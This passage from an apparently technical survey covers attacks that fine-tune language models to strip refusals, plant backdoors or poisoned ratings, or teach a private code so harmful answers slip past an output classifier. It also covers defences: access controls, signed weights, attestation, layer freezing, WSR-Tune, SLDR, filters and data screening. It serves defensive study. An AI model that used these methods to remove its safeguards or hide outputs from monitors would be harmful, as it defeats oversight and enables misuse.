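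The user who rates answers can't write them, doesn't decide when the provider retrains, and has no guarantee that the altered model will pass the provider's tests and go into service. The product of this user's scores is 0.09, the lowest above zero. That is less than a third of the figure for the fine-tuning service, but the difference in danger may be smaller, because a successful attack through ratings would affect everyone who uses the shared model, while a model altered through fine-tuning would stay in the applicant's account. The 0.09 is also the least certain of the four figures. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, insecure code was easier to instil than new falsehoods in open answers, so an assessor would need a separate score for each aim.

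For open weights, every factor is 1 if the attacker has enough hardware. The factor for starting a run would be far lower for someone with a laptop and a trillion-weight model. But they may not need to train anything. MITRE's list of tools an attacker can obtain includes "uncensored" models, some of which other people have fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. Anyone assessing an open-weight model should therefore also check whether altered copies can already be downloaded.

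## Denying attackers the ability to train

An attack through training needs three things: control over the data or the objective, a training run, and a way to use the result. A defender can stop the attack by removing any one of them. The best one to remove depends on the attacker's route, so no single control covers every case.

| Control | Whom it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
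| Not offering fine-tuning | Customers | Theft, insiders, and models that customers trained before the closure |
| Vetting customers | Anonymous or fraudulent customers | A stolen account, or an approved customer with a false story |
| Separate permissions to run and to train | Staff and software that only need answers | Accounts that hold both permissions |
| Approval by a second person | A lone insider, or a thief with one account | Two people acting together, or a careless approver |
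| Short-lived credentials | Thieves who copy a program's key | A thief who acts before the key expires |
| Protected weight storage | People who want to steal or overwrite the weights | The storage system's own administrators |
| Signed weights | Anyone who alters a model after its approval | Bad training before the approval |
| Delayed or reviewed feedback | Users who rate answers dishonestly | Dishonest ratings that look ordinary |

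None of these controls applies to weights that a developer has already released. Federated learning is also hard to restrict, because its purpose is to train the model on users' devices. The operator can vet the devices and limit how much each update changes the model, but it can't block all of them from training.

### OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning

A company can deny its customers training access by not selling it. OpenAI ran the service that researchers used in many of the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and it is closing that service in stages. OpenAI gives three dates:

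- On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model.
- On 2 July 2026, it stopped accepting them from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs.

Customers can keep using the models they have trained until OpenAI shuts down their base models. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, so a model trained from one of these on the last permitted day would normally work for about a week. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

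OpenAI gave a commercial reason, rather than a safety one, for closing self-serve fine-tuning. In an email to developers quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company said that fewer customers need fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions better and prompting has become cheaper and faster.

Whatever its motive, the closure stops an attacker from starting a training run as a new customer, but one who takes over an active customer's account can still train until January. The July cut-off removed dormant accounts, whose owners would probably be the slowest to notice an intruder. A model altered before the closure keeps working until its base model shuts down.

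Some of the same models can also be trained through Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its own cloud. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to let existing customers train versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and run the trained models until October 2027. An assessor who checked only OpenAI's own service would wrongly conclude that nobody outside the company could train GPT-4.1 after January.

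### What other providers offer

Anthropic has left the fine-tuning of its Claude models to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described its Bedrock platform as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude models. Claude 3 Haiku was then Anthropic's smallest model. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed it as the only Claude model, alongside Amazon's own models and several of Meta's Llama models.

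Google gives customers far more freedom. As of November 2026, Google Cloud offers three ways to fine-tune Gemini models: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, customers can combine up to 16 reward functions, write their own in Python, or have their own program score each answer. They can also save partly trained versions, compare them and continue training from the best one. These options let customers supply data, choose much of the training objective and see detailed feedback.

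Google may be more selective about who can fine-tune its newer models. In *Allowlist request*, a Google developer forum post, a user asked for permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because only Gemini 2.5 models appeared as options.

Requiring permission lets a provider vet its customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the controls that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS document. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances. OpenAI raises customers' usage tiers as they pay more, with thresholds from $5 to $1,000. Identity checks make a customer easier to trace and ban. Past spending is weak evidence of honest intentions, since $1,000 is a small sum to a criminal group. Neither check limits what customers can train once approved, so a provider also needs to restrict the training jobs themselves.

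### Permissions for staff, software and raters

Most people and programs that use a model need its answers and have no reason to change its weights. A company can therefore give them permission to run the model but not to train it. The cloud platforms in Ansari's comparison already support separate roles for running and training a model.

The separation matters especially for the secret keys that programs use to identify themselves. A shop's chatbot needs a key to query its model. If the same key can start a training job, anyone who finds it in the shop's code can train the model. The company also has to restrict who can deploy new weights, because someone with that permission could swap in weights they had trained elsewhere.

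Requiring a second person to approve each training job protects against a lone insider or a single stolen account. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 20 chance of taking over any given employee's account, and taking over one doesn't make it easier to take over another. The chance of taking over both the engineer's and the approver's accounts is then 1 in 400. If the approver clicks "yes" without reading, the chance goes back to 1 in 20. The approval should apply to one fixed version of the data, code and settings. Otherwise an engineer could get approval for a harmless job and change the data afterwards.

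You can't ask an automated account whether a request looks odd, so its keys need tighter limits. A thief who copies a key at a random time can use it for six months on average if it lasts a year, but only for half an hour if it lasts an hour. Short-lived keys don't help against someone who controls the machine that requests them, since that person can request another. A training run may also continue long after the key that started it has expired, so the system should check permissions again before the new weights go into service. The company can give an AI agent a key that works for only one task, such as reading the loss values from a single run.

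A provider that trains on user ratings can't shut out every rater, but it can decide how and when the ratings count. If it counted at most five ratings per account, an attack with 100 poisoned ratings, like the one Hillel and colleagues tested with financial news, would take 20 accounts. Retraining once a month instead of once a day gives staff time to look for groups of accounts that act together. It also limits the attacker to about twelve chances a year to see what worked and try again. However, the model also learns more slowly from honest users.

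### Signed weights

A company may keep attackers out of its training system and still find that someone has replaced the finished weights. It can detect this with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. When a developer approves a model with weights θ₀, it computes the hash H(θ₀) and signs it with a private key. The machine that serves the model then follows this rule:

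load θ only if H(θ) = H(θ₀) and the signature on H(θ₀) is valid

If an intruder trains the stored model by even one gradient step, its hash no longer matches the signed hash and the file won't load. To bypass this check, the intruder needs the signing key or control of the program that runs it.

Signing can't correct training that went wrong before the approval. If an insider poisons the data and nobody notices, the developer will sign a poisoned model. The rule also has to cover adapters, because loading one changes the model's behavior without changing the base weights or their hash.

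### Attestation

Customers of a company that checks its own signatures still have to trust that the check took place. Attestation gives them evidence from the hardware about which program and weights are running. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that protects its code and data even from someone who controls the operating system. In outline:

1. The hardware computes a hash of what the isolated part has loaded.
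2. It signs the hash with a key built into the chip.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with one that the developer has published.

Large models don't fit easily into these environments. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built a system called AFTUNE that checks fine-tuning without putting the whole job inside one. The provider trains on ordinary chips and divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. It records hashes of the numbers at the edges of each block. Afterwards the customer picks some blocks, and a trusted execution environment recomputes them to see whether the results agree. If one audit has a 10% chance of catching a fraud, 20 independent audits catch it with probability

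1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Zero-knowledge proofs, a purely mathematical alternative, require far more computation. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes of extra computation to produce a single token from a model with 13 billion weights.

AFTUNE protects customers from a dishonest or hacked provider that skips the agreed training or plants a backdoor. It doesn't protect the provider from a customer who submits harmful data, because an audit would only confirm that the provider had trained on that data as agreed.

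#### The case for attestation against a fine-tuner

Ansari argued in September 2026 that attestation can work against someone who fine-tunes a model, where monitoring alone or enforcement alone fails. Monitoring records what the model does, and enforcement blocks some of it, but fine-tuning can remove any enforcement that depends on the model's own behaviour. Attestation checks which model is running, so it reveals the change even if the altered model behaves well in tests.

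Ansari rated 20 controls against attackers of low, medium and high capability. Against fine-tuners, the ratings for attestation and some of the enforcement controls were:

| Control | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of the running model | Adequate | Partial |
| Output filtering | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Rules on what an AI agent may do | Partial | Inadequate |
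| Isolating the agent's tools | Partial | Inadequate |
| Emergency shutdown | Partial | Inadequate |

Ansari also rated attestation as only partial against a low-capability fine-tuner, which is odd, since a control that stops a stronger attacker should stop a weaker one. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 controls, but only for how ready they were to use. Ansari made the enforcement ratings deliberately harsh by giving no credit for external safeguards, such as a separate output filter or account suspension.

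Checking that a model's weights match an approved version works best when the fine-tuner wants other people to trust the altered model. An insider who swapped the weights behind a public chatbot would fail the check, but someone who runs stolen weights in private has no reason to submit to one. A fine-tuning customer who removes a model's refusals may pass, because the provider authorised that training run. A failed check proves only that the weights differ from the approved ones, and the cause could be a backdoor or a routine update that nobody registered.

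In May 2026, none of the four providers offered this kind of attestation through its model interface. Much of the hardware exists, including Nvidia chips that support attestation, and Ansari estimates that providers could adapt the hardware within two to three years.

### Protecting the weights from theft

A thief with a copy of the weights can train it without any of the developer's permissions or checks. The usual scale for protection against theft comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises them:

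| Level | What the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions |

Encrypting the stored files isn't enough for the higher levels, because the machines that serve the model have to decrypt the weights to use them. Another approach is to slow down copying. The 2025 paper aims to raise the time needed to smuggle weights out from minutes or hours to days or years, as a step from SL3 to SL4. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 8 trillion bits. Sending that much data would take about 2.2 hours at a gigabit per second, or 93 days at a megabit per second. The slower rate gives the company much longer to notice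 the theft.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments. The report found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because a company might not detect one and would have reasons not to disclose it.

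Google DeepMind ties its security levels to what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that the company sets level 2 for a model that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company recommends level 4 for a model that can automate machine-learning research, but says the whole field must take this on together. It says its levels match RAND's goals and principles, not the specific measures in RAND's report.

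SL5 would require changes to buildings as well as software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites US government specifications for classified facilities, radio-shielded rooms and protected cables. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes special hardware to protect weights where an ordinary trusted execution environment isn't secure enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years.

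### Guidance and law

Most legal thresholds apply to a model's original training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it. Removing a model's refusals takes far too little computation to reach such thresholds. If fine-tuning a model trained with 10²⁵ operations takes a millionth of the original computation, it uses 10¹⁹ operations. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. For this model, that is over 300,000 times as much as the fine-tuning uses.

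Guidance for the original developers deals with the problem more directly. Companies can sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to use safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning. One example in the code is limiting access to vetted users. Signatories also agree to protect a model's weights, unless the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

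In the US, NIST's voluntary draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, warns that offering fine-tuning through an online interface can greatly reduce a developer's options for preventing jailbreaks. Neither the code nor NIST's draft bans fine-tuning services.

Governments could also make cloud companies check who rents their chips. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim for the US to require these checks for advanced AI development. Such a rule works best for large customers with long training runs. A fine-tuning job that costs a few hundred dollars would be hard to tell from any other small rental. Williams and colleagues, whom Ansari also cites, would begin with voluntary guidance and duties for the original developers before regulating the companies that modify models.

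### Training an open-weight model instead

Closing a fine-tuning service may achieve little if attackers can download and train a model that is nearly as good. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. On that estimate, keeping attackers from training the newest closed model denies them about three months of progress.

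Providers let customers train some older models, such as GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024). Ending that access may not deny attackers any capability, because an attacker who wants the most capable model that will obey any request would do better with Kimi.

For the newest models, even a three-month delay helps, because it gives defenders time to find and fix software flaws with a model whose refusals attackers can't yet remove. The gap in particular skills can also be larger than the overall gap. Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models in the simulated network attack described earlier, and Moonshot says it has reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro. A closed model may therefore be more useful to a hacker than one would expect from a three-month gap.

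Attackers who lack the hardware to train an open-weight model can rent it, or they can use a cloud company's fine-tuning service, which is easier. Microsoft offers fine-tuning of Qwen3 32B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.3 70B, and promises the same "low friction experience" as with OpenAI's models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists several versions of Gemma 4. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so customers give up some capability for convenience.

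The objection is weakest for harms that depend on a particular model. Someone who trains a private copy of Kimi can't use it to corrupt the answers that ChatGPT gives other people, or to extract text that only GPT-4o memorised. Controls on insiders, automated accounts and user ratings therefore stay useful no matter how good open-weight models become.

### What closure costs

Customers fine-tune models to make them cheaper and faster as well as more accurate. Microsoft reports that Docusign, which sells electronic signature software, used fine-tuned models to cut its cost per document by more than half and double its speed. Demand for older models has also lasted. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February post on Microsoft's blog, reports that hundreds of customers have put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two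 models.

In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked whether the money they had spent training GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Some customers may switch to an open-weight model and run it themselves. They would then lose the safety test described in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, which covers 13 categories of harm and can block a fine-tuned model from use. Ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals, so some honest customers could end up with a less safe model than they had before.

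If providers close their fine-tuning services, safety researchers outside the companies lose a way to study closed models. The earlier experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals and on emergent misalignment in GPT-4o relied on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Outsiders could repeat them only on open-weight models, and they wouldn't know whether the results hold for the closed models that many people use. A provider could keep fine-tuning open to vetted researchers and give them separate copies that no customer can query. An attacker could still break into a researcher's account, but a few dozen accounts are much easier to watch than a service open to the public.

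## Limiting what a permitted training job can change

A provider that keeps its fine-tuning service open can still limit what a customer's training job does, because the job runs on the provider's machines. The provider chooses the algorithm, the number of steps, which weights may change and any extra data to mix in. It also serves the finished model, so it can filter the model's inputs and outputs. It can combine these limits with screening the training data and testing the finished model.

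### What the provider controls

These limits don't apply to someone who downloads a model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that the attacker chooses the training budget after the model's release, when the developer can no longer change the defence. A safeguard that survives 100 hostile gradient steps may fail after 1,000, and almost any attacker who can afford 100 steps can also afford 1,000. When the training runs as a job on a provider's service, the provider can stop it after 100 steps.

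The amount of training affects how unsafe a model becomes. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on customer data in which one example in ten was harmful. The share of unsafe replies to harmful test requests was 3.5% after training on 500 examples and 30.7% after 2,000. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that existing defences for fine-tuning services fail under persistent training. A cap on training should therefore apply to the total across a customer's jobs, since some services let a new job continue from the result of the last one. A cap can't be the only defence, because ten examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023.

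The provider can also restrict which training settings customers can choose. Li and colleagues describe researchers who used the loss values from Google's fine-tuning service to design prompts that made Gemini models follow planted instructions. Google responded by setting minimums for the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per gradient step). This also made the service less useful to honest developers.

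Some defences need control of both training and serving. In BackdoorAlign, which Li and colleagues also cover, the provider adds a few safety examples to the customer's data, each starting with the same secret string of 150 random tokens. The string becomes a backdoor that triggers safe behaviour, and the provider then puts it in front of every user's prompt. Eleven safety examples brought safety close to its original level with almost no loss on the customer's task. The method would fail with released weights, because whoever runs the model could leave the string out.

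### Safety examples and penalties

The simplest method is to mix harmful requests paired with refusals into the customer's data. If T(θ) is the loss on the customer's examples and S(θ) the loss on the safety examples, training minimises

L(θ) = T(θ) + λS(θ)

where λ (lambda) grows with the share of safety examples. When the customer's data pushes the probability of refusing down, the second term pushes it back up.

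The effect of adding safety examples to the training data varies by model. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned several models on school mathematics problems, with and without extra safety examples equal to a tenth of the data. They sent the models harmful requests directly and through three jailbreak methods, and averaged the four success rates. For Llama-2-7B, the safety examples cut the average from 20.8% to 13.6%, but mathematics accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, jailbreaks succeeded more often with the safety examples.

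The choice of safety examples may matter more than their number. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several low-overhead defences that a provider could add to its service. The best overall was interleaving the training data with safety examples that an aligned model predicts much better than a misaligned one does.

A provider can instead penalise movement away from the original weights, θ₀:

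L(θ) = T(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

The last factor is the squared distance between the new and old weights, and ρ (rho) sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model has one weight, d is how far it has moved, and the customer's loss is ½(d − 4)². Training moves the weight by 4 without the penalty and by 4/(1 + ρ) with it, so by 2 if ρ is 1 and by 1 if ρ is 3. The penalty holds back useful learning as much as harmful learning, because it depends only on distance.

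Lisa combines both ideas. It alternates between training on safety examples and on the customer's data, and penalises changes to the model's weights since the last switch. In tests by Kim and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, ordinary adapter training gave a jailbreak rate of 25.9% and an accuracy of 36.2%. Lisa cut the jailbreak rate to 10.0%, but accuracy fell to 14.4%. On Qwen2.5-7B, Lisa barely lowered accuracy but didn't reduce jailbreaks.

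A narrower penalty applies only to changes in the first few tokens of a reply, where safety training has most of its effect. Li and colleagues report that this penalty does little against openly harmful training data. An attack that used only harmless-looking examples also got past it.

### Freezing layers

A provider can also forbid changes to the parts of the model that seem to produce refusals. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* against an attacker who knew which parts were protected. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. The researchers removed a model's refusals by fine-tuning. They then ran the original and altered models on the same text and copied the original's internal activity at one layer into the altered model. Refusals returned once the copied layer was deep enough, which suggested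 that protecting every layer up to that depth might preserve them.

Freezing the early layers did not stop the attack. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and let the attacker train the rest on 100 harmful examples. The model refused 92–96% of harmful requests before the attack and at most 1% afterwards. Refusal also fell to near zero in the five other models they tested. The damage had moved to later layers. Refusals now returned only when the researchers copied activity at layer 27 or 28, whereas copying at layer 15 had been enough when no layers were frozen.

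Freezing helped against small amounts of harmful data. On Llama, it worked with ten harmful examples but not with twenty-five. When 5% of a customer's 100 examples were harmful, the model still refused 74–92% of harmful requests and learned the customer's task. At 15%, it refused only 8–14%. Freezing would therefore help an honest customer whose data contains a few harmful examples, but an attacker could get around it by supplying more.

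### Weight-space reparameterization

Freezing individual weights may fail to protect a model's refusals because refusals depend on combinations of weights. Suppose refusal depends on the sum w₁ + w₂. If the trainer freezes only w₁, training can still change the sum by changing w₂. The trainer can instead describe the two weights by their sum and their difference, freeze the sum, and train only the difference. Training can then raise w₁ by 1 while lowering w₂ by 1, which leaves the sum and therefore refusal unchanged.

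Kim and colleagues apply this idea to whole weight matrices in a method called WSR-Tune. Its stated objective is to minimise the loss on the customer's task while keeping the loss on safety examples within a small margin, ε, of its original value:

minimise T(W₀ + ΔW) subject to S(W₀ + ΔW) ≤ S(W₀) + ε

The method approximates this by freezing and never checks the inequality during training:

1. Run the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and record the activity entering each weight matrix W.
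2. Find the directions in which that activity is strongest, and collect a full set of directions, strongest first, as the columns of a square matrix U.
3. Rewrite the weights as W̃ = WU. This loses nothing, because W = W̃Uᵀ.
4. Measure how strongly the safety loss depends on each entry of W̃, and freeze the top 10%.
5. Train the other 90% on the customer's data.

For Llama-2-7B, finding the directions took about ten minutes and the training took 39 minutes. Kim and colleagues tried the method on six chat models, training the Llama-3 models on competition mathematics and the others on school mathematics.

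| Model | Jailbreak success, ordinary training | With WSR-Tune | Task accuracy, ordinary training | With WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8% | 6.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 45.9% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.7% | 6.4% | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3% | 5.6% | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6% | 2.7% | 67.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4% | 5.0% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

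The two Llama-2 models improved a lot and the others only slightly. Some of the smaller differences could be noise, since the training used a single random seed. On Llama-2-7B, freezing 30% of the entries gave a worse jailbreak rate (8.1%) than freezing 1% (6.8%), which is hard to explain except as noise.

The new coordinates also contribute less than they appear to in the table. When Kim and colleagues froze the most important 10% of Llama-2-7B's weights in the ordinary coordinates, the jailbreak rate fell from 20.8% to 9.2%. Changing coordinates before freezing the weights lowered the rate by another 2.3 percentage points, but also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, training an adapter in the ordinary way gave a jailbreak rate of 5.8%, about the same as WSR-Tune, and an accuracy of 25.3%. A provider would do better for that model with the plain adapter, or with the adapter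 version of WSR-Tune, which had a jailbreak rate of 4.2% and an accuracy of 24.0%.

The larger gap is that every customer in these tests was honest, and the training data contained nothing harmful. The jailbreaks came afterwards, from people who hadn't influenced the training. There is therefore good evidence that WSR-Tune protects some models against accidental damage, but none that it would stop a customer who sets out to remove the refusals. Such a customer might work around the frozen entries by training the other 90%, as the attacker worked around frozen layers.

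### Repairing the model afterwards

A provider can also let the job run normally and then repair the result. Safe LoRA compares the model's weights before and after its original safety training to find the directions associated with safety. Where the customer's adapter departs too far from those directions, Safe LoRA keeps only the part of the adapter that lies along them. Kim and colleagues found that on Llama-2-7B this cut the jailbreak rate from 25.9% to 8.3%, but also lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 31.1%.

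Lee and colleagues tried a repair that needs no safety data. They split the change that training made to each weight matrix into separate directions and deleted the two largest. This restored refusals on four models after short attacks. But on Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary variations in training weakened the repair. On the same model, an attacker who knew about the repair defeated it by spreading the change over more directions.

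Selective layers recovery and dynamic routing (SLDR), the method by Zhang and colleagues, trains a repair adapter and switches it on only for requests that look harmful.

To choose where to put the adapter, the provider takes the original model and strengthens or weakens one layer at a time by a fraction α (0.1 or 0.2). It counts how often each version refuses harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill time". The layer's score is

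κ = (c⁺ − c⁻)/α

where c⁺ and c⁻ are the refusal counts with the layer strengthened and weakened, and the provider keeps the larger result from the two values of α. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 scored +200, so strengthening it made refusals more common. Layer 12, right beside it, scored −185.

After the customer's job finishes, the provider trains an adapter on only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring layers, using 100 harmful requests paired with safe replies. The provider freezes all other weights and uses the ordinary supervised loss on those replies.

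The router then compares each incoming request with N known harmful and N known harmless ones:

S(x) = (1/N) Σ [cos(r(x), hᵢ) − cos(r(x), bᵢ)]

Here r(x) is the model's internal activity for request x, hᵢ and bᵢ are its activity for the i-th harmful and harmless examples, and cos measures how closely two patterns of activity point the same way. If S(x) is above 0, the repaired model answers; otherwise, the customer's unrepaired model does.

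Zhang and colleagues tested SLDR on four models. The customer's task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, and 100 of the 1,000 training examples were harmful.

| Model | Unsafe replies, no defence | With SLDR | Task accuracy, no defence | With SLDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.4% | 0.2% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.2% | 0.2% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
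| Mistral-7B | 49.4% | 0.1% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

SLDR also kept Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe replies to 0.2%, instead of 36.7%, when all the training data was harmful. Results were similar when the customer's task was news classification, mathematics or writing code.

The choice of layers seems to matter little. Putting the adapter on the remaining layers instead gave 0.9% unsafe replies on Qwen and 0.2% on Mistral. Most of the protection probably comes from the safety examples. The router is there to keep the repair from hurting performance on the customer's task. Without it, accuracy on news classification dropped from 84.3% to 72.7%.

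The router is also the most obvious target for an attacker. In its main test it separated harmful requests from news articles perfectly, but these are easy to tell apart. A fairer test would include harmless questions about poisons or hacking. When Zhang and colleagues translated harmful requests into Zulu, 61.5% of the replies were unsafe, little better than the 66.8% from the original model before fine-tuning. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the router, though they acknowledge that someone could write requests that score below the threshold, which would then go to the customer's model without any repair. Training on the customer's data also changes the internal activity that the router reads, so hostile data might distort the score.

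### How much useful learning survives

A defence that blocked all learning would be perfectly safe and worthless to the customer. One way to measure the cost is the share of the customer's improvement that remains:

share kept = (A − A₀) / (A₁ − A₀)

A₀ is the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, A₁ its accuracy after fine-tuning without the defence, and A its accuracy after fine-tuning with the defence. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 70.6% of the film reviews correctly before fine-tuning, so A₀ is 70.6%. With that figure, the results that Zhang and colleagues report give the following values.

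| Defence | How it works | Unsafe replies | Accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 11.4% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Lisa | Alternates with safety examples and penalises movement | 1.9% | 74.5% | 18% |
| Antidote | Removes weights linked to harmful replies | 1.6% | 84.8% | 65% |
| Panacea | Adds a calculated change to the weights afterwards | 6.4% | 89.8% | 88% |
| One-shot FT | Retrains on a single safety example | 3.9% | 90.5% | 91% |
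| BDS | Gives suspicious examples less weight | 1.6% | 91.6% | 96% |
| SLDR | Repairs two layers and routes requests | 0.0% | 92.4% | 100% |

At 74.5% accuracy, a customer whose model was trained with Lisa would have paid for training and received less than a fifth of the benefit. How much of the benefit is lost depends on the task. On school mathematics, the model trained with Lisa scored 76.7%, higher than the 72.1% from undefended training.

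### What an output filter still catches

An external filter still works once training has removed a model's refusals. After the attack with 100 harmful examples and no frozen layers, Lee and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to judge Llama-3.1-8B's replies to harmful requests. It rated 94–98% of them unsafe, so a provider using it as a filter would have withheld nearly all of them.

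This complicates the SLDR results, because Zhang and colleagues used the same classifier to count unsafe replies. Filtering the undefended model's output with it would also have brought the score to 0%, without repairing the model. Internal repairs are useful mainly against harmful replies that a filter misses. A second judge, GPT-4o, gave SLDR an average of 1.09 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5, against 1.47 for BDS, which suggests that SLDR's benefit extends beyond one classifier's scores.

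Filters work best on plain answers to dangerous requests, such as instructions for making a weapon. They work less well when the reply looks innocent by itself. For example, Zhang and colleagues used a test request for an email that impersonates Microsoft's HR department to collect employees' personal details. The email looks like an ordinary staff notice, so a filter needs to check the request as well as the reply.

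A customer can also train the model to hide its answers. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-4 a private code, then had it answer harmful requests in that code. The output classifier didn't flag the replies, and the model still refused the same requests in plain English. The code limited what the model could express, and a provider that knew about the method might learn to detect it.

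Other harms from fine-tuning need different checks. A filter for dangerous topics isn't designed to catch a planted security flaw in a program, or confident but wrong advice about a car's brakes. The provider would need a code analysis tool to find the flaw and a tool with accurate information about brakes to find the bad advice. Memorised text can also get through unless the provider compares replies with the books or personal records it wants to protect. SLDR wouldn't help much in these cases either, because its router would probably classify an ordinary coding question as harmless and leave the repair switched off.

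The provider can also act on what the filter finds. One blocked reply may be a mistake, but hundreds from the same fine-tuned model are a good reason to suspend that model and examine its training data. This works only while the provider itself serves the model.

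## Telling harmful training jobs from harmless ones

The limits described so far apply to every customer, including honest ones. If a provider could tell which training jobs are harmful, it could block those and allow the rest. Inspecting jobs could replace these limits only if it caught nearly all the harmful jobs and rarely blocked a harmless one.

An inspector can examine the data a customer submits, the behaviour of the trained model, or the change in its weights, Δθ. The provider of a fine-tuning service can examine all three. A company that gets a finished model from a supplier can usually examine only the model's behaviour and weights, and a customer who queries a hosted model can examine only its behaviour.

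### Screening the data

The simplest check runs each training example through a moderation filter, a program that rates text for harmful content. This can catch a customer who uploads openly harmful requests paired with answers that comply. However, *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, showed that harmless-looking data can also introduce harmful behaviour, so checking examples one at a time can't be enough.

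In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran the data from eight known attacks through OpenAI's moderation filter. The filter flagged nothing in most of the data sets. The two sets with the most flags took their examples from HelpSteer, an ordinary collection of helpful answers, and the filter flags 10.75% of HelpSteer itself. One flagged passage was a harmless reflection on death. In one of these two sets, 10 of the 1,000 examples were adversarial, and the filter missed all ten.

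Reading a sample of the data has a similar weakness. Someone who reads 20 of those 1,000 examples at random has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing none of the adversarial ones.

### Testing the trained model

A provider can also test the trained model before the customer gets to use it, as OpenAI does. Egler and colleagues gave their eight altered models the same 330 harmful requests that Qi, Zeng and colleagues used in 2023. Many of the models looked fairly safe when asked directly. They gave harmful answers only when a request came in the form they had been trained to answer, such as in a private code or with a particular system prompt, which the attacker knows but a standard test doesn't include.

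### An auditing agent

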